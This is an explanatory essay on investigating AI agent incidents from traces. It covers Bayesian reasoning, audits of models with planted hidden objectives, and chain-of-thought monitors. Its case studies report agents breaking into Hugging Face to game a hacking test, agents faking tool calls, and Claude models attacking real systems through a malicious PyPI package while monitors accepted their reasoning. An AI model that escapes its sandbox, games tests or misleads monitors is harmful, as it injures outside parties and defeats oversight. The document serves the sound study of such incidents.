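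Investigators can partly address the problem of models recognising tests by making tests more like ordinary work, or by studying milder and more ambiguous behaviour, which they can observe without a dramatic scenario. They can also compare runs in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. Aditya and Gerson did this for Kimi K2.5 and found nearly identical rates, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for safety risks, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to deal with awareness that never appears in writing. Developers can already use such access to alter a model's internal state during a test, but an investigator who has only a footprint can't.

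### When nobody can rerun the system

After an incident, an investigator may be unable to run the system again because it is gone or its owner refuses. She can start by checking whether the existing record continues past the point where the rival goals predict different actions. If it stops earlier, studying it more closely won't separate those goals.

If it does go further, she can look for changes she didn't make herself. Perhaps the company twice extended the report's deadline, and the agent rented fewer processors both times. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because something else may have changed in the same weeks. She may also be able to compare several runs of the same task. In the July 2026 incident, 34 of the 43 runs contained no unsanctioned actions. An investigator could look for anything that tended to happen early in the other nine runs but not in those 34, such as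 the official route failing.

An investigator has to make sure she has all the relevant records. When Anthropic first looked for break-ins by its models, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It missed a set of other transcripts in which models also had internet access. One of these contained a fourth incident, which was found only after the company had disclosed the first three.

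If the model still exists but the original situation doesn't, an investigator may be able to rebuild the situation from the log. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work so far and continue from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues used edited versions of such summaries to simulate the moment before Mythos 5's attack, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator generated plausible replies from the model's tools, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often.

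Testing a different model is a poor substitute for testing the one involved in an incident. For example, Kimi K2.5 often warned the investors, while DeepSeek v3.2 never did. Incident responders should therefore save the model's weights, its instructions and a copy of the machine before fixing anything.

If the investigator can't run anything, she can still test predictions against records she hasn't opened, such as the bills for processors from the weeks after the agent submitted its report. She should write down what each explanation predicts before she asks for the bills, so that she can't adjust either explanation to fit them.

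## Combining the evidence and checking its reliability

An investigator has to combine her evidence into a judgement. Suppose a firewall detects an unexpected outbound tunnel from a company's server, like the one ROME opened at Alibaba. The server runs scheduled jobs and a coding agent. All the probabilities in this example are invented. When something odd happens on the server, the investigator expects the cause to be a misconfigured job 90% of the time, a human intruder 8% of the time and the agent acting unprompted 2% of the time. She then finds that the tunnel opened while the agent was making tool calls, which are the commands it runs through other software.

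| | Misconfigured job | Human intruder | Agent acting unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Chance of an outbound tunnel | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Chance that it coincides with the agent's tool calls | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.0027 | 0.0020 | 0.0057 |
| Final probability | 26% | 19% | 55% |

To apply Bayes' rule to several explanations at once, she multiplies the numbers in each column and divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.0104. Based on the tunnel alone, she would have suspected an intruder, with a probability of 73%. The timing makes an intruder much less likely, because an intruder has little reason to work only while the agent is busy.

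If there is a 55% probability that the agent did it, there is still a 45% chance that it didn't. The evidence may justify suspending the agent's network access for a day, which does little harm, but it doesn't justify announcing that the agent has gone rogue.

### Two motives for one tunnel

Concluding that the agent acted unprompted still leaves its goal unspecified. Suppose the investigator splits the 2% between two motives, assigning 1.5% to fetching a blocked software package for the agent's task and 0.5% to securing a way back into the server later. With either motive, the agent would open a tunnel with probability 0.3, and the tunnel would coincide with its tool calls with probability 0.95.

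The final probabilities are 41% for the package and 14% for the way back in. The odds between them are still 3 to 1, as they were before she looked at any traces. The second motive is now about 27 times as probable as it was, but the whole increase comes from evidence that the agent opened the tunnel, not from evidence about why it did. The increase could easily be mistaken for strong evidence of a sinister plan.

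Evidence that the agent used the tunnel after the task ended would help distinguish the two explanations. If the chance of such use were 5% for an agent that wanted the package and 60% for one that wanted a way back in, seeing it would change the odds to 4 to 1 in favour of the way back in.

### How far the answer moves

Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if each one takes account of the traces already counted:

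P(both traces | explanation) = P(first | explanation) × P(second | explanation, first)

If the company's flow records also show the tunnel, they are a second record of the same event. They would show it no matter who opened it, so their likelihood is close to 1 under every explanation, and they don't change the explanations' relative probabilities. An investigator who entered 0.01, 0.5 and 0.3 a second time would wrongly conclude that a misconfigured job was almost impossible.

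The figure of 0.3 for the timing is based on the assumption that a misconfigured job runs on its own schedule. If the fault is in a tool that the agent uses, the tunnel will open whenever the agent calls that tool, and the figure should be closer to 0.95. The table shows the effect of this and some other changes.

| Change to the calculation | Misconfigured job | Human intruder | Agent acting unprompted |
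|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 19% | 55% |
| Tunnel counted twice by mistake | 1% | 37% | 62% |
| Fault in a tool that the agent uses | 53% | 12% | 35% |
| Misconfigured jobs open tunnels 3% of the time, not 1% | 51% | 13% | 36% |
| Misconfigured jobs open tunnels 0.5% of the time | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Agent starts at 1%, misconfigured job at 91% | 36% | 26% | 38% |

Leaving out an explanation can distort the result as much as a bad guess. For example, the agent may have followed an instruction that somebody planted in a file. If the investigator moves 2 percentage points of prior probability from the misconfigured job to this explanation, and gives it likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.95, it becomes the most probable explanation at 48%, and the probability that the agent acted unprompted falls to 29%. She could not have detected the omission from her original calculation, because a poor fit for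 every explanation suggests that one is missing, but one of hers fitted quite well.

Her starting probabilities depend on which past cases she compares this one with. The four break-ins that Anthropic found in its 481 million transcripts give a rate of one in 120 million, while UK AISI's hacking exercise gives nine in 43. Neither rate is wrong, but the first comes from a pool that included many tests with nothing to hack, and the second comes from an exercise with an open internet connection. For an agent with hacking tools and internet access, the second rate is a much better guide.

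### Audits of models with planted secrets

Researchers can measure how often investigators reach the right answer by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking others to find it. In an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, four teams investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score models' answers. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not. Because only one team lacked access to the weights and data, the result can't show how much that access mattered.

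In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran many more audits. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Half the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All then received one of two kinds of further training to stop them disclosing that behaviour.

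The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in some tests, use one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best extra tool, which generated many different openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

Detection depended heavily on how the model had been trained. When the model had learned the hidden behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, the best tool found the behaviour 86.6% of the time. When it had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, the tool was hardly better than chat. Tools that read or altered the model's internal states gave a modest average gain on the easier group, from 40.2% to 46.9%, and almost none on models that had learned from conversations. An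 investigator examining an unfamiliar system doesn't know which group it belongs to.

An audit that finds nothing is often weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Using chat alone, the auditor detected a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. It missed the deference 73% of the time, so a report of no deference is at most about 1.4 times as likely when a model isn't deferential as when it is. One method can also find what another misses. When the auditor was given transcripts from an automated testing program, it detected the deference in 41 audits but the concern for animal welfare in only 37.

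Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that produced good clues didn't always help the auditor. Sometimes it hardly used the tools, sometimes it couldn't tell the clues from noise, and sometimes it had the right clue but didn't form the right hypothesis. An investigator given more telemetry could have the same problems.

These scores probably overstate how well someone working from a footprint would do. The auditor could question the model as much as its budget allowed, had ten guesses, and knew there was something to find. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that had none.

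### Actions with and without reasoning

A study OpenAI published in December 2025 found that monitors did substantially better when they saw both a model's actions and its written reasoning than when they saw only the actions. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that run through the same layers several times before writing each token.

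The gap sometimes grew with the number of passes. In tests where the prompt contained a cue that could sway the answer, one small model's final answers sometimes became shorter and stopped mentioning the cue, though its reasoning still mentioned it. These are selected illustrations, and the pattern wasn't consistent. But a monitor that read only those answers would have missed the cue's influence.

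*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) sets out when reasoning can help. It defines uplift as the gain from adding reasoning to what the monitor already has:

uplift = monitor's score with prompt and reasoning − monitor's score with prompt alone

For properties that the prompt and output determine, such as whether code bypasses its tests, a model's reasoning can help a monitor only if it contains information about the output that the prompt doesn't. A perfect monitor that could see the code wouldn't need the reasoning. Honest reasoning could still help identify the model's motives, because it might distinguish between motives that lead to the same output.

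### Hugging Face's view of the intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. Before anyone had identified the attacker, Hugging Face correctly concluded from more than 17,000 logged events that an autonomous AI system had run the whole attack (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company stated no motive for the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

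Hugging Face also suggested that the model responsible was either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open one without any. OpenAI (2026) describes the main model as an internal research prototype that was never intended for release, a possibility Hugging Face had not listed.

The two companies established the connection from traces. According to OpenAI, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files in an outside storage account that the agents had used, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. In its investigation, Hugging Face also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Matches this specific are very unlikely to arise by chance, so the companies could tell who had done it without considering motive.

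*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's later reconstruction, in which the company concluded that the agents were trying to "steal the test solutions". By then it knew that the agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to break into software through a specified flaw, and it had recovered some of their logs from a machine they had used as a base. The selectivity of the attack supports this conclusion, because the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar test.

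### What the transcripts changed

METR came to a different conclusion after investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal answers.

To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string called a flag. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for not using the specified flaw. Many were also convinced their task was impossible, which would mean there was no proper solution to steal. They hoped records of other runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked.

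OpenAI describes the aim much as Hugging Face did, as cheating by finding the solutions. METR's reading is more convincing for most of the agents, because those agents already had the flags. Agents with either motive would have targeted datasets connected with the test, so the choice of those five datasets is strong evidence that the attack was about the test but does almost nothing to distinguish the two motives.

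The agents feared a scorer that didn't exist. They could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated. An investigator who knew the real scoring rule but not the agents' beliefs might have rejected the hypothesis that they wanted to pass the test, because the attack did nothing to help them pass.

Some of the best evidence about the agents' purpose did not depend on knowing their reasoning. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that wanted access to Hugging Face for its own sake would have had no reason to focus on unsolved tasks. The pattern fits agents that turned to cheating when the official route was blocked, as in the experiment with office shortcuts.

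A few agents tried to take down their own targets, or ran other experiments that could ruin their chances of passing their own task, to gather information for the group. The wish to pass doesn't easily explain this. It looks like a willingness to sacrifice for others, but the agents recruiting them often chose ones that had little budget left, or told them that they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag. If the recruits believed that, they were giving up very little.

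People with access to the inside of a system can still misread the evidence. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and noticed that the agents were using a software store as a message board. But they didn't see what the activity could lead to, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

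METR's evidence has weaknesses too. The agents had faked tool calls in at least 7% of the transcripts, though all the fakes investigators found were small and obvious tests. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

The copies tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One copy's summary didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code under a harmless description. A second copy, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning the case was. An investigator who treated their agreement as two independent opinions would be counting the same bias twice. METR acknowledges the problem and can't rule out that some of the analysis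 was deliberately misleading.

### Four break-ins by Claude

Anthropic's models entered outside systems in four incidents. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company, but a misconfiguration had given it real internet access. The model opened an account using a disposable email address and uploaded three versions of a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

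An outsider with only these traces would probably have suspected an ordinary thief collecting passwords. The transcript supplied a better explanation. According to a document in the exercise, someone at the fictional company would regularly install a package with a particular name. Nobody had yet registered that name on PyPI. Mythos 5 registered it and waited for that person to install its code.

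The transcript also misled the investigators. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) presented the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet was a simulation. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn this interpretation and regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

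The assessment changed partly because of experiments. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its commands one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said this about the results of only about 1% of its actions. The researchers then replayed the moment when the model committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. With these signs, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs instead of 11%, but it continued to act against the target in about 45% of runs with or without them.

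If the model had attacked only because it believed the environment was simulated, evidence against the simulation should have made it attack less often. Attacks became less frequent only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Mythos 5 then always gave up its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. These replays began partway through a transcript in which the model was already misbehaving, and this may have made it more likely to continue.

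Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In replays of the incident, Opus 4.7 engaged with the company's systems in some way about 69% of the time, and adding a record showing that the business was long established made no real difference. A banner saying access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7's behaviour therefore depended on whether it seemed to have permission. The victims' logs wouldn't have shown this difference from Mythos 5.

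All four runs of that exercise attacked the same company because of the same coincidence of names, so the later three added hardly any evidence to the first. An outsider who didn't know this might infer a grudge or a commercial motive from the four attacks. OpenAI reports a similar case in which the name of a fictional target matched a real internet domain.

The other two incidents show how little an outsider can learn from whether an attack stops. An internal research model recognised a real company's name and left it alone, but when researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence of a moral objection. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a stranger's machine and continued until its budget ran out, but its transcript shows that it had tried eight times to abandon the task, using a command that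 didn't work.

Reasoning can mislead automated monitors as well as people. Anthropic tested new monitors that read reasoning on past incidents and found that they would have caught all but the one involving Mythos 5, where they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. A monitor that saw only the actions couldn't have been misled by that reasoning. This is a good reason to have one monitor assess the actions before another reads the model's explanation, though it doesn't show that action-only monitoring is better overall.

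### Wording the report

An investigator's report should state the activity, the plan and the goal separately, because the evidence for each can differ so much. For the tunnel, she might write:

- Activity: The server opened an outbound tunnel while the agent was making tool calls (above 99%). The agent opened it without being told to (55%, with reasonable assumptions giving anything from 29% to 63%).
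- Plan: The agent wanted to fetch a blocked package (41%) or to have a way back into the server (14%). The 3-to-1 odds between these come from a starting guess and not from the traces.
- Goal: No judgement. The evidence doesn't distinguish an agent that only wants to finish its task from one with longer-term aims.
- What would change this: A fault in one of the agent's tools, an instruction planted in its files, or use of the tunnel after the task ended.

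Each percentage is an overall probability, so readers don't need to multiply one line by another. When the traces don't bear on the question, "no judgement" is better than a low percentage, because a reader could mistake "10%" for a finding. She should say which traces share a source and mark anything that relies on what the system said about itself.

The same wording shows how the evidence on the Hugging Face attack developed. The percentages here are illustrative.

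| | From Hugging Face's traces, mid-July | With OpenAI's records and the transcripts, late August |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | An AI system broke in and took credentials (95%) | OpenAI's agents did so during a hacking test (above 99%) |
| Plan | No judgement: data theft and preparation for another attack both fit | To learn how the test was scored (75%) or to steal solutions (20%) |
| Goal | No judgement | To get a passing score (90%); no judgement on whether they valued the score for its own sake |

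In the last column, the goal is more certain than either plan because both plans serve it. So an investigator can sometimes be fairly sure of a broad goal but unsure how the system meant to achieve it. If she claimed a more specific goal, such as that the agents cared about their own scores and not each other's, she would have to lower the percentage.
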